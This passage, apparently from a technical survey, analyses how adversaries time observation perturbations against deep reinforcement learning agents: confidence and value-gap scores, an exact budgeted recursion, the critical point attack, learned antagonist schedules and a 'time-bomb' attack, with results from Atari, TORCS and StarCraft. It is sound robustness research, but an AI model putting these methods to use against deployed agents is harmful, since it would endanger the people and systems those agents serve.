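Perturbing step 1 added nothing, since perturbing step 2 alone causes the same loss of 1.62. Perturbing step 0 alone causes no loss, but perturbing steps 0 and 2 together causes a loss of 8.91, more than five times the loss from the uniform attack, which perturbs all three steps. The uniform attack causes a loss of only 1.62 because the perturbation at step 1 steers the victim away from the branch that contains the −10.

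Changing the threshold doesn't help. Any threshold low enough to include step 0 also includes step 1, so a budget of two runs out before step 2 and the loss is 0.81. The value gap in the state before the −10 reward is 11, and either score would be high there, but the attacker reaches that state only after perturbing a step at which the victim has no preference.

### A victim that already plays badly

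Yu and colleagues also proved that both scores are useless against a sufficiently bad victim. Their Proposition 1 starts from the function

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

which is the expected return from taking a in s and the worst possible action at every later step. The victim has learned −Q instead of the true values and takes the action with the highest estimate, which is the action with the lowest Q. It therefore follows the worst policy there is. An attack can't reduce its return, and switching it to an action with a different Q-value makes it play better.

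Perfect training would produce such a victim if someone had reversed the sign of every reward. All its one-step costs in the identity are zero or negative, but its confidence and value estimates still rise and fall like those of a good agent.

The proposition is less damaging to the scores than it sounds, because its victim already does as badly as possible. No schedule can hurt such an agent, so bad timing is not why the attack fails, and few attackers would target it anyway. In a milder, more realistic version, a generally competent victim is confidently wrong in certain states.

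*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. The score for an A3C agent was the difference between the largest and smallest log-probabilities, a variant of the preference score. For an agent trained with APE-X, which builds on DQN, the score was the value gap. One step before the agent died, the score was in the top 5% of scores in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. The agent's own actions had led to its death, so a random action at that point would have done little harm. An attacker relying on the score would attack at many of these moments, and some of the attacks might save the agent.

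### The scores against random timing

How much do these failures matter in ordinary games? Yu and colleagues ran the comparison that Lin and colleagues left out, testing both scores against random timing at the same attack rate. The victims were DQN agents, and the attacker used FGSM with ε = 0.01 on only the newest of the four stacked frames. The average returns over ten episodes were as follows, where the first column of returns comes from runs with practically no attacks:

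| Game | Attack rate | No attack | Random steps | Value threshold | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 |
| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 11,057 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 |

Timing attacks by the preference score did more damage than random timing in all four games, with a very large difference in Pong, so confidence is useful for deciding when to attack. The value threshold was no better than random timing in Pong, though Kos and Song had found it much more effective than a fixed schedule there. The results outside Pong are noisy. In Space Invaders, the standard deviation under random attacks was 754, which is probably why the average was higher than with no attack.

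A schedule that Yu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning lowered the return further in every game, to −21 in Pong and 446 in Riverraid, so attacks timed by the scores do much less damage than is possible. It's not clear how much of the difference comes from errors that lose little return themselves but set up later errors that lose more, as in the tree. The FGSM perturbations here didn't target a particular action, and a trained schedule could also do better by learning in which states they work.

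That second advantage could be large. When the attacker had to compute both the scores and the perturbations from a substitute agent, no rule beat random timing in any game except Pong. Yu and colleagues suspect the reason is that too many perturbations failed.

### Strong preferences over small differences

An A3C agent's action probabilities show which action it favours and how consistently, but not how much return depends on the choice. Training encourages the agent to favour the better action even when it is only slightly better. If two actions have expected returns of 1.00 and 0.99, a well-trained policy may choose the first 99% of the time. The preference score is then 0.98, although choosing the wrong action lowers expected return by only 0.01.

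Grushin and colleagues tested their scores against a direct measurement. They ran an episode up to a chosen step, replaced the agent's next n actions with random ones, let the agent play on, and recorded how much discounted return it lost. They repeated this until the average loss was precise to within 0.2, and collected these measurements at 1,000 steps per agent. With n = 1, the average loss is the return lost by taking one random action, which equals V(s) minus the average of Q(s, a) over all actions.

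The relationship between score and measured loss was reportedly noisy and weak. In Beamrider, a single random action had very little effect on the A3C agent unless the difference in log-probabilities was above 5, meaning the most likely action was more than about 150 times as likely as the least likely one. Even at the highest scores, many moments showed almost no loss after as many as four random actions. In Pong, the loss after four random actions didn't rise steadily with the score, and scores between 4 and 8 seemed too low for the loss measured. The Pong agent won nearly every point, so an agent can play well and still produce unreliable scores.

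Some of the apparent false alarms may still be good targets, because a random action is a much weaker test of a time step than the worst action. If one of nine actions reduces the agent's reward by 9 and the others have no effect, a random action reduces it by 1 on average, while an attacker who can force the worst action reduces it by 9.

Grushin and colleagues also point out that the usual way to evaluate a score, attacking the steps it ranks highest, can reveal false alarms but not decisive moments with low scores. An attacker who can perturb only a few steps doesn't need to find all of those moments, but someone using the same score to decide when a human should supervise the agent does.

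### Good play with inaccurate values

The value gap measures consequences directly, but the attacker has only the victim's estimates of Q, and an agent can play well with poor estimates. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, explains why. In a problem with two actions, the action gap of a state is the absolute difference between their values under optimal play. If the error in each estimate is smaller than half the gap, the agent still ranks the actions correctly. If the gap is tiny, the agent may rank them wrongly, but the worse action is then worth almost as much as the better one.

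Farahmand turns this into a bound on the return an agent loses through errors in its Q-values. If the probability of a nonzero action gap no larger than t is at most c·t^ζ, the lost return is at most proportional to ε^(1+ζ), where ε is the largest Q-value error. A larger ζ means fewer states have very small gaps. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95, the error shrank as γ^k over k rounds of training, and the lost return shrank roughly as γ^(1.85k).

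The bound means that an attacker can't infer from a high score that the agent's estimated value gaps are accurate. If the true values of two actions are 1.0 and 0 and the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4, the agent chooses correctly, but the estimated gap is 0.2 instead of 1. A large action gap lets such an error persist without hurting the agent's play.

With more than two actions, the value gap also depends on the estimate of the worst action's value, and a trained agent seldom takes that action. *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions* (Korkmaz, 2021) found that agents trained to resist adversarial perturbations estimate the values of non-optimal actions less accurately than ordinary agents do. The value gap may therefore be least reliable for agents trained this way, and an attack on one may fail because it was made at the wrong time steps.

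An attack also pushes the victim into states it rarely encountered in training, so its estimates there have had little correction. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* addresses a related problem in estimating how much each perturbation helps the attacker. It bounds these estimates for unseen states because overestimates weaken the attack.

### High value with nothing at stake

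In Pong, a threshold on the value estimate V can pick the wrong moments. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the victim is certain to score and V should be high, but no action can change the outcome. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) builds a DQN variant around the observation that in many states the choice of action doesn't affect what happens. The network therefore computes a value for the state and a separate advantage for each action, then combines them into Q-values.

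The value output of this design can mislead an attacker, even though it looks convenient. If the network simply adds the state value and the advantages, a constant added to the state value and subtracted from every advantage leaves all the Q-values the same, so nothing forces the state value to equal V. The paper removes this ambiguity by making the advantage of the chosen action zero. Without that constraint, an attacker would do better to set a threshold on the highest Q-value.

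### The straight road and the corner

Sun and colleagues give the clearest example of two measures identifying different moments to attack. The preference score needs a list of actions, so for this comparison they trained an A3C agent to drive a car in TORCS with only seven steering positions. On the trajectory they plotted, the preference score pointed to steps 65 to 95, when the car was on a straight stretch of road. The damage measure from their critical point attack, which predicts how far an error will move the car from the centre of the road, pointed to steps 105 to 135, when the car was near a corner.

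The attacker using the damage measure needed to perturb only one step to have the same effect as the attacker using the preference score, which needed about 80 steps, or 20% of a 400-step episode. In Pong and Breakout, by contrast, the two measures rose and fell at similar times.

Sun and colleagues explain that the agent has stronger preferences on the straight because it earns more reward there. Higher reward alone can't explain this, since adding the same amount to every action's value changes no preference. The rest of the explanation may lie in their reward function, which multiplies the car's speed by the cosine of its heading angle and subtracts the speed times its distance from the centre. A steering error therefore loses more reward per step at high speed, even if the car can easily recover. Near the corner the car is unstable, and an error can end the episode and with it all future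 reward. An accurate value gap would include that loss, so the example is stronger evidence against using A3C's probabilities in place of values than against the value gap itself.

Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, define a state's criticality by how much the expected return varies across actions. They note that even on an empty straight road, a sharp turn may send the car into a wall, although most other actions make no difference. The variance can be low in such a state. If nine actions are worth 10 and one is worth 0, the variance is 9, while an even split between 10 and 0 gives 25. The gap between the best and worst actions is 10 in both cases, so an attacker who can force the worst action should be indifferent between them.

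To match human judgement better, Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it. This makes the score worse for an attacker, because a good driver almost never swerves into a wall and the weighted variance would be close to zero. An attacker cares about the probability of inducing the swerve.

A DDPG agent with real-valued steering outputs a single angle and no probabilities, so it has no preference score. If the policy is instead a bell curve over steering angles, the least likely action is always at one end of the range, whatever the road looks like. An attacker with access to the network that estimates Q can still search for the angle with the lowest value, but the search will often lead to extreme angles that the victim rarely tried, where the estimates are based on the least data.

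## Planning several steps ahead

Single-step scores miss errors that do little harm on their own but lead to states where the next error does a lot. An attacker who can predict the result of each choice can find these combinations by planning. In a small environment with known rules, the attacker can compute the best plan.

### The exact solution for a small environment

Let Wₜ(s, b) be the lowest expected return from step t onward that the attacker can force from state s with b perturbed steps left. It is 0 once the episode is over, so the attacker starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state and remaining budget, it compares waiting with spending one perturbed step now:

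wait = Σ over a of π(s, a) · [r(s, a) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · Wₜ₊₁(s′, b)]

strike = min over a′ in F(s) of [r(s, a′) + γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a′) · Wₜ₊₁(s′, b − 1)]

Wₜ(s, b) is the smaller of the value of striking and the value of waiting, or just the value of waiting if b = 0. F(s) is the set of actions that a perturbation of the allowed size can induce in s. If s isn't fragile, F(s) contains only the victim's own action, and the attacker gains nothing by striking.

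*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proved that a recursion of this form solves a related problem, in which an adversary can change the environment's rewards and transition probabilities at up to D steps. The decision maker in that problem knows how many changes remain and chooses the best response. In an observation attack, by contrast, the victim follows a fixed policy, so only the attacker makes choices.

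The decision tree of Yu and colleagues shows why the recursion helps. An attacker with two perturbations should strike at step 0, because that makes a return of −8.1 possible, while waiting allows nothing lower than −0.81. An attacker with only one should wait, because striking at step 0 leaves none for step 2 and the victim still earns 0.81. The right decision in the same state depends on the remaining budget, so a score computed from the state alone cannot always be right.

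*Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied such a recursion to attacks that alter observations. The recursion tracks each victim's true state, the state the victim believes it is in, and each attacker's unspent budget. In the paper's example, two attackers faced two victims that moved among three locations for five steps. The optimal attack left the victims with about 51% of their normal reward, which was 61% of what they earned under random attacks. The example is a weak test of timing because, if one attacker is enough to deceive a victim, the budgets covered attacks on both victims at every step and the attackers didn't need to save any for later.

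Even this tiny game has up to 9,801 combinations of true states, believed states and budgets. According to Mannor and colleagues, their algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the horizon, the budget and the number of actions, and roughly with the square of the number of states. An Atari console's 128 bytes of memory can hold about 10^308 different contents. Most never occur in play, but those that do are still far too many to list. The attacker would also need exact transition probabilities and would have to work out F(s) for every state by testing which actions a perturbation can induce there.

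### The critical point attack

Practical attackers plan only from the current state, usually with a learned model. In Lin and colleagues' 2017 "enchanting attack", for example, the attacker chooses a bad state, plans a sequence of actions that leads to it, and perturbs the victim's observations to induce those actions. Sun and colleagues argue that this attack often fails because the attacker can't predict or control the victim accurately for long. In their critical point attack, the attacker plans only a few steps ahead and waits until one or two wrong actions are enough for the attack to succeed.

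The attacker first trains a prediction model that takes a state and an action and outputs the next state. Sun and colleagues used about 20 million frames from the victim's own training, which an outsider would rarely have. At each step t of the attacked episode, the attacker then does the following:

1. It simulates the next M steps with the victim acting normally. This gives a baseline state sₜ₊ₘ and its score T(sₜ₊ₘ), where the divergence function T is a hand-made measure of danger.
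2. It lists the possible sequences of N wrong actions, with N no larger than M. For each sequence, it simulates the victim taking those N actions and then acting normally until step t + M, which gives a state s′ₜ₊ₘ.
3. It computes the predicted damage, |T(s′ₜ₊ₘ) − T(sₜ₊ₘ)|.
4. If the damage exceeds a threshold Δ, it attacks for the next N steps. Otherwise it leaves the victim alone and repeats the process at step t + 1.
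5. To attack, it uses the Carlini-Wagner method to induce each action in the chosen sequence.

In one TORCS episode, for example, the attacker waited at step 36 because the model predicted that no steering error there would cause enough damage. It attacked at step 64, when the model predicted that a wrong turn would put the car in danger by step 67.

Sun and colleagues describe the attacker as choosing the most damaging sequence, but their pseudocode returns the first one whose damage exceeds Δ. If Δ is low, an attacker following the pseudocode may choose a weak sequence when a stronger one is available at the same moment.

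### Results in Pong, Breakout and TORCS

The settings differed by environment:

| | Pong | Breakout | TORCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | A3C | A3C | DDPG |
| What the model predicts | Console memory | Console memory | Car's sensor readings |
| Divergence T(s) | Ball-to-paddle distance × probability that the ball nears the right edge | Ball-to-paddle distance × probability that the ball falls to the bottom | Distance from the centre of the road |
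| Forced steps N | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Look-ahead M | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Effective Δ | 9 to 56 | 23 to 43 | About 0.82 |

In Pong and Breakout, the planning attack needed at least two consecutive perturbed steps to keep the paddle from reaching the ball. Attacks timed by the preference score needed at least six steps in Pong and five in Breakout for a similar effect. Planning saved only three or four steps in these games, far fewer than in TORCS, where timing by the preference score placed the attack on the straight road instead of at the corner.

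In TORCS, the attacker tried 200 steering angles, spaced 0.01 apart between −1 and 1, at every step. It looked three steps ahead because a steering error takes a couple of steps to take effect. The best threshold was about 0.82, and the attack usually made the car crash or lose control. Sun and colleagues tested the predictions by running the attacks in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The attack identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how common such moments were. If a fifth of the tested cases had ended in a crash, a model that always predicted no crash would have been about 80% accurate.

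### What the attacker has to get right

The divergence function requires knowledge of the task. Someone has to decide which quantities matter, such as the distance between ball and paddle in Pong or the distance from the centre of the road in driving, and the attacker has to be able to read them. The Atari model predicts console memory because the images don't give the ball's position directly. But the victim acts on images, so simulating its later actions requires turning the predicted memory back into images. Sun and colleagues don't describe this step.

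They tried using the reward as T, which would have made the attack more general, but predicted rewards became inaccurate as the number of steps grew. Their antagonist attack trains a second agent instead of using the divergence function, but it needs three perturbed steps in the Atari games rather than two.

Another problem is that the absolute difference in T counts a change as damage even when it makes the victim safer. Suppose the car is heading for a point 0.9 from the centre of the road and a different steering angle would bring it back to the middle. The predicted damage is 0.9, which is above the best threshold, so the attacker might correct the victim's mistake. Using T(s′ₜ₊ₘ) − T(sₜ₊ₘ) without the absolute value would prevent this.

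The model's errors accumulate because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Sun and colleagues evaluated their model on one-step predictions, although the TORCS attack depends on three steps in a row. A longer horizon would reveal more delayed damage but make the predictions less reliable.

Enumerating action sequences also limits the attacks to short plans. With six actions, there are 36 sequences of two steps, 7,776 of five and about 60 million of ten. With 200 steering angles, there are 8 million sequences of three steps. Even with N = 1, the TORCS attack needs 600 model predictions at every time step, plus three for the baseline. A short plan can also miss the best schedule. In Yu and colleagues' tree, forcing two actions at a time never leads to the −10 reward, but forcing three does, because the victim would take the middle action anyway.

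The search also assumes that the attacker can induce every action it considers. Sun and colleagues rely on the Carlini-Wagner method, which they say has a 100% success rate on individual inputs. Under a strict limit on perturbation size, the attacker would have to exclude from the search any actions it can't induce.

The threshold Δ has to suit both the task and the divergence function. In Pong, the largest effective value was about six times the smallest, but in Breakout it was less than twice the smallest. The recursion on state and budget has no fixed threshold. Under it, the attacker perturbs a step when doing so would cause more damage than saving the perturbation for later. The damage a saved perturbation could do tends to shrink as the episode nears its end.

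### Spreading a budget over a window

*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* limits the total change to the victim's actions over a window of H steps to B, instead of limiting the number of steps attacked. Its myopic attacker can change each action by up to B/H, while its look-ahead attacker can divide B unevenly across the window.

To decide how to divide the budget B, the attacker runs a copy of the victim in a copy of the environment until the end of the window. At each simulated step, it uses the victim's network to compute a change that should reduce the reward. It then shrinks the whole sequence of changes to fit the budget, applies only the first one, subtracts its size from B, and plans again. The budget resets when the window ends.

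How the attacker shrinks the sequence determines how concentrated the attack is. Suppose the planned sizes are 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and B = 3. If B limits the sum of the sizes (an L1 norm), the attacker subtracts 0.5 from each and sets anything negative to zero, leaving 2.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. If B limits their Euclidean length (an L2 norm), the attacker scales every size by the same factor, giving about 2.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. An L1 limit can therefore restrict the attack to fewer time steps without an explicit rule to skip any.

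The main experiments used a PPO agent in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with ten episodes per attack. With H = 5 and B = 3, only the look-ahead attack succeeded. At B = 5, the myopic attack also had a clear effect, but the look-ahead attack did much more damage. Its advantage shrank at higher budgets, where both attacks were severe. In one episode, the spacecraft touched down, then lifted off again and hovered until time ran out, wasting fuel. After step 270, the attacker stopped altering the spacecraft's sideways movement and changed only its vertical thrust.

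Attacks with H = 10 were generally weaker than those with H = 5 and the same B. But with H = 10 the budget is renewed half as often, which halves the total available over the episode, so the comparison doesn't show that looking further ahead weakens an attack.

In the pseudocode, the copy of the environment advances with the victim's unaltered actions, so the attacker rates future steps along the path the victim would take without interference. The attacker accounts for the effects of its own changes only by planning again at each step. The copy also starts with the same random seed as the real environment, which gives the attacker knowledge of chance events that a real attacker wouldn't have. To bring the copy up to date, the attacker replays all earlier actions at every step, for a total of about 500,000 in a 1,000-step episode.

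### Perturbing now to change a later action

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, predicted the victim's actions instead of the environment's states. Their attacker has no access to the victim's network or training environment and learns only by watching the victim play. They trained a model on 500 recorded episodes to predict the next ten actions from recent observations and actions. It was 97% accurate in Pong, 82% in Space Invaders and 83% in Cartpole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart.

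They used this model for a "time-bomb" attack, which perturbs one observation to change the victim's action a chosen number of steps later. The observations in between are clean, but the perturbation puts the victim on a different path, which eventually leads it to a different action. In their example, an attacker wants a truck carrying explosive fuel to crash five seconds after the perturbation, leaving time to get away.

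The attack worked better in Space Invaders than in Pong, and better on A2C agents than on agents trained with Rainbow, an extension of DQN. But it used perturbations of up to 0.3 in the L∞ norm, more than 40 times the 0.007 at which Lin and colleagues stopped their optimiser. Success rates were consistently above 70% for all agents and games only when the perturbation size exceeded 0.7, which is hardly stealthy even at a single step.

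A changed action is also a weak measure of success. Once the victim is on a different path, many of its later actions will differ anyway, and the new action need not be harmful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the new path often does little harm to the score. When they tried to reduce the score directly, their computed perturbations lowered it hardly more than random noise of the same size. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), a study of robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, raises a similar concern about effects that persist after an attack ends. If the attack isn't compared with matched non-adversarial perturbations, the lasting effect may come from the size and duration of the disturbance.

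Zhao and colleagues also found that their perturbations became less effective once an attack had begun. They suspect the victim was entering states that weren't in the recorded episodes, where the model was poor at predicting the victim's actions. For the same reason, an attacker who has only watched good play can't easily tell which wrong action would do the most damage.

### Planning with learned models since 2025

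*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is the recent work closest to the wait-or-strike comparison. The attacker directly changes the actions of agents playing in teams in the combat game StarCraft II. It disrupts one randomly chosen agent for one step, then disrupts the teammates most likely to respond for the next three. Each episode allows one or two of these four-step attacks.

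To choose when to begin a burst, the attacker uses a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict future states and observations. From these predictions, it estimates how much team value a burst would destroy if it began now or at any of the next 19 steps. A softmax turns the 20 estimates into probabilities, and the attacker begins now with the probability assigned to the current step. This probability is 5% if all the estimates are equal. At the default temperature of 0.5, it rises to 28% if the current estimate is 1 higher than all the others. Unlike the exact recursion, this calculation leaves out how an early burst might set up a later one.

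Across six scenarios, the attack reduced the average win rate of ordinary teams from 98.7% to 39.4%, compared with 78.6% under random attacks. The random attacks chose agents and actions at random as well as timing, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. In a separate test on two scenarios, Lee and colleagues randomised only the starting times, kept the number of attacks the same, and found that planned starts did more damage. Because planning at every step took a lot of computation, they also trained a network to predict the value loss directly.

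The computation needed to plan ahead has limited other attackers too. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), the attacker is an AI assistant that tries to damage a human team's performance. It could plan the full game by dynamic programming when it used a simple cognitive model of its influence on the team, but only five rounds ahead when it used a more flexible machine-learning model.

Learned models have also made it easier to attack victims with real-valued actions. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng (2020) learned the environment's dynamics and then used them to attack MuJoCo agents, which did more damage than attacks without a model. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also replaced the hand-made divergence function. They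 fitted a dynamics model to 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour (6,000 transitions) and trained a second network to distinguish safe demonstrations from the behaviour of an agent still learning the task. The attacker uses gradients to find a perturbation whose predicted next observation looks least like the demonstrations, so it doesn't have to enumerate actions.

This attack beat others with the same access in 12 of 15 combinations of environment and perturbation size. But it looks only one step ahead and perturbs every step. A threshold on the learned score could be used to choose which steps to attack, although an observation can differ from the demonstrations without being dangerous.

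In much of the 2026 work on attacks and learned models, the model belongs to the victim. *TRAP* (2026) targets agents that imagine several possible futures and rank them before acting. *WMAttack* (2026) searches for the most effective attack method and settings against such agents, and *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) proposes altering the dynamics in the victim's model so that the attacker's chosen policy appears optimal. *CIVA* emphasises that perturbations can also build up in the memory of agents with a recurrent model. A perturbed step can then matter even if the victim's action at that step stays the same. To plan exactly against such a victim, the attacker would have to include the victim's memory in the state s, which makes the recursion even larger.

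## Training a second agent to choose the moments

An attacker can also do without a model of the environment and learn its timing by trial and error. Because the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat the victim and its environment as one larger environment. At each step it sees the state s and chooses b, which is 1 to strike and 0 to wait. If δ(s) is the perturbation it would apply in s, the probability of reaching s′ next is

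P′(s′ | s, b) = Σ over a of π(s + bδ(s), a) · P(s′ | s, a)

This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms can search for a good attack policy. The attacker doesn't need to know π or P, but it must play many episodes against the victim. The value it learns for a state includes the damage from its later strikes, so in principle it can find the set-up errors that single-step scores miss.

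### The antagonist attack

Sun and colleagues called their second agent the antagonist. It is a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a pair (p, a′). If p is above 0.5, the attacker perturbs the observation to make the victim take action a′. Otherwise the victim acts normally.

During training, the antagonist plays whole episodes against the victim, and its reward at each step is the negative of the victim's. A counter records the perturbed steps. Once it reaches the budget, the program ignores p until the episode ends. Sun and colleagues trained a separate antagonist for each budget from one to five steps. The number of perturbed steps needed to reduce the victim's reward significantly was:

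| Environment | Victim's task | Perturbed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Return the ball | 3 per life |
| Breakout | Return the ball | 3 per life |
| InvertedPendulum | Balance a pole on a cart | 2 |
| Hopper | Hop forward on one leg | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | Run on two legs | 5 |
| Walker2d | Walk on two legs | 3 |

In the two Atari games, that is one step more than the critical point attack needed, but fewer than timing by the preference score required. The last four environments have real-valued actions, so there was no preference score to compare with. The counts there don't show how much of the effect came from choosing the moment and how much from choosing the action. A forced movement that topples the Hopper at one moment might also topple it at many others.

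The design is also limited because the antagonist sees the game state but not the counter. In any given state, it must therefore make the same choice whether it has one strike left or five, even though the best choice can depend on how many remain, as the recursion on state and budget showed.

### A price for every perturbed step

Yu and colleagues avoided the counter by charging the attacker for each strike. Their antagonist only chooses between attacking and waiting, and any existing method can craft the perturbation. Its reward at each step is

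−r − λb

where r is the victim's reward and λ is the price of a perturbed step. A strike pays off only if it lowers the victim's eventual return by more than λ, after allowing for its effect on later strikes. The price of the next strike is the same however many came before it, so the antagonist doesn't need to know how much of a budget remains.

The difficulty is now in choosing λ. In Pong, a point is worth 1, and antagonists trained with λ = 10 or λ = 1 never attacked. With λ = 0.1 the antagonist perturbed 5.3% of steps, and with λ = 0.001 it perturbed 15.8%. None of the five values tried produced a rate between 0% and 5.3%.

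As a starting point for the penalty on each perturbed step, Yu and colleagues suggest dividing the most return the victim could lose by the number of steps in an episode. In Riverraid, a game about flying a plane along a river, this gives 12,912 / 1,773, or about 7.3. With that penalty, an antagonist that perturbed every step would incur penalties at least as large as the return it destroyed, so it has to find steps where a perturbation does more damage than average. For Pong the formula gives 0.016, but they used 0.1 in their longest run.

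### Does the price match the budget?

Yu and colleagues offer a proof that the penalised problem and the budgeted problem have the same solutions. It is simple to show that a solution to the penalised problem also solves the budgeted one. Suppose a schedule minimises the victim's return plus λ times the number of strikes, and it uses n strikes on average. If another schedule used no more strikes and left the victim with less return, its total would be lower, so the first schedule would not be the minimum. The first schedule is therefore the best available for a budget of n strikes on average.

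The other direction of the proof starts from a budget and finds a matching penalty λ per strike. It describes each attack policy by how often it visits each state and how often it strikes there. The victim's expected return and the expected number of strikes are both linear in those frequencies, so the budgeted problem is a linear program. By duality, some λ exists for which the best policy within the budget is also optimal for the penalised problem.

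The original problem requires b₁ + … + b_L ≤ B in every episode, but the proof in the appendix requires only that the expected sum be at most B. An attacker can therefore strike more than B times in some episodes if it strikes fewer times in others.

In the decision tree that Yu and colleagues used against the simple scores, an attacker can do more damage under an average budget than under a hard one. Without discounting, the best single perturbation lowers the final reward by 2, and the best pair lowers it by 11. With a hard budget of one perturbation per episode, the attacker can lower the reward by at most 2. With an average budget of one, it can perturb two steps in half of the episodes and none in the rest, which lowers the reward by 5.5 on average.

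No value of the per-strike penalty λ makes a single strike the attacker's best choice in this tree. The best single strike yields 2 − λ and the best pair yields 11 − 2λ, so one strike beats two only if λ is above 9. Both values are then negative, and not attacking is better. The pair is best when λ is below 5.5, and not attacking is best when λ is above 5.5. At exactly 5.5, the pair, no attack and any random mixture of the two are equally good, including mixtures that exceed the budget. The penalized and budgeted problems therefore share a solution at λ = 5.5 but don't have the same set of solutions. The experiment on the tree fits this calculation, since the antagonist learned the best pair with λ = 1 and λ = 0.1 and never attacked with λ = 10.

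An average attack rate is enough for comparing attack rates, but an attacker needs a hard limit per episode if a detector raises an alarm after a fixed number of suspicious inputs. In the Atari experiments, the rate varied between episodes. In Space Invaders, for example, it averaged 10.3% with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. Adding a counter to the trained antagonist would enforce a limit, but the antagonist would have learned without one and might use up its attacks before the best moment.

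The experiments also differ from the theory in using discounting. The Atari antagonists had a discount factor of 0.99, so damage 100 steps away counted for about 37% of its size, which made long set-ups less attractive. Yu and colleagues also tried no discounting (a factor of 1) in Pong and Space Invaders, and neither factor was clearly better.

### Learned timing against the scores at equal rates

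To compare the simple scores with random timing, Yu and colleagues measured how often each trained antagonist attacked and set the other rules to attack at the same rate. In Pong, random timing barely affected the victim, but the antagonist made it lose every point in all ten test games.

The next table gives results for all four games, including those for the same penalty per attack after a shorter training run. Each cell shows the attack rate followed by the victim's return.

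| Game | λ | Learned, 10 million frames | Learned, 200 million frames | Best simple rule at the latter rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.1 | 5.3%, −20.5 | 3.9%, −21.0 | −11.4 (preference score) |
| Space Invaders | 1 | 26.0%, 714 | 10.3%, 104 | 398 (preference score) |
| Seaquest | 1 | 21.8%, 414 | 13.5%, 362 | 662 (value threshold) |
| Riverraid | 10 | 27.8%, 888 | 17.9%, 446 | 3,495 (preference score) |

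With more training, the antagonist did more damage with fewer strikes in every game. The difference from the simple rules is very large in Pong and Riverraid but less certain in Seaquest, because the return under the value threshold there had a standard deviation of 375 over ten episodes.

After only 10 million frames, the results were more mixed. In Riverraid, the simple rules did as well or better when the attacker perturbed fewer than about 20% of steps. In Space Invaders, Seaquest and the tank game Battlezone, the returns varied too much to separate the methods clearly. The early antagonist had probably not learned enough, at least in Riverraid. In Yu and colleagues' longer run, the fully trained antagonist perturbed 17.9% of steps in that game and left the victim with about an eighth of the return it got under the best simple rule. Yu and colleagues instead suggest that a small budget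 leaves less need for a strategy.

These budgets are also much larger than those of Sun and colleagues. An unattacked game of Pong lasted about 2,500 steps, so 3.9% is roughly 100 strikes if attacked games are similar in length. That is nearly five strikes for each of the 21 points the victim loses, compared with three for the antagonist of Sun and colleagues. Part of the difference may be that Yu and colleagues used weaker, untargeted perturbations, while Sun and colleagues' antagonist could choose which wrong action to induce.

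### Which moments the antagonist picks

To check whether the antagonist had just learned a better threshold for the preference score, Yu and colleagues computed that score and the victim's highest Q-value at every step the antagonist attacked. Both values were spread over a wide range instead of gathering at the top, so no threshold on either one could reproduce the antagonist's schedule.

It is unclear from the histograms whether the low-scoring steps set up later errors or simply occurred in fragile states. One could test this directly by replaying the same schedule and replacing the victim's action outright at each chosen step. If the schedule's advantage over the preference score disappeared, fragility would be the main explanation.

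### Whether a schedule carries over to another victim

In their black-box tests, Yu and colleagues computed the perturbations on a substitute agent with the victim's architecture but a different random start. The antagonists trained for 10 million frames. The attack still worked well in Pong, where one antagonist brought the return down to −17.2 by perturbing 3.1% of steps. Another lowered the return from 18.4 to 14.7 by perturbing only about 0.1% of steps, or two or three in a normal game.

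Elsewhere the learned schedules, like the simple scores, did no better than random timing. Yu and colleagues conclude that perturbations may transfer between agents but that the key steps don't transfer easily. They also suspect that the perturbations themselves failed. This fits the results better, since timing can't matter much when perturbing more than half the steps has no effect. In Riverraid, one antagonist perturbed 59.9% of steps and the victim's return was 11,176, slightly above the 11,057 it earned without perturbations. In Seaquest, perturbing 39.0% of steps lowered the average return only from 1,280 to 1,252.

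It is also unclear whether any schedule transferred from one agent to another. The simple scores came from the substitute, but Yu and colleagues don't specify which agent the antagonist played against in training. If it played against the real victim, the Pong result shows that perturbations transfer but is no evidence about timing. To test the schedule alone, an experimenter could train the antagonist on one agent and use it on another, with perturbations computed on the second agent's network.

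### Deciding when and deciding what

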